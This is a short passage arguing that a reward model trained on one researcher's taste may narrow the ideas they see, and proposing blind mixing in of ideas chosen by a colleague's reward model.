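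This may matter more for ideas than for pictures. Someone who sees only their favourite kind of landscape loses little, but a researcher often needs an idea they would have dismissed. Kant's young poet had to sharpen his own judgement before he could recognise the fault in his poem. A reward model that had learned his early taste would have kept supplying poems with the same fault.

One remedy is to reserve part of the output for ideas that the personal reward did not choose, much as some random choices made the AI-run Picbreeder archives more varied. Random research ideas would waste more of a reader's time than random images, so a colleague's reward model might be a better source. It ranks pairs of ideas as the researcher does about 75 percent of the time, so most of its suggestions should be worth reading, and some will reflect the two people's disagreements. The researcher would have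 to rate the ideas without knowing which model chose them, because knowing might lower the ratings of the colleague's ideas.
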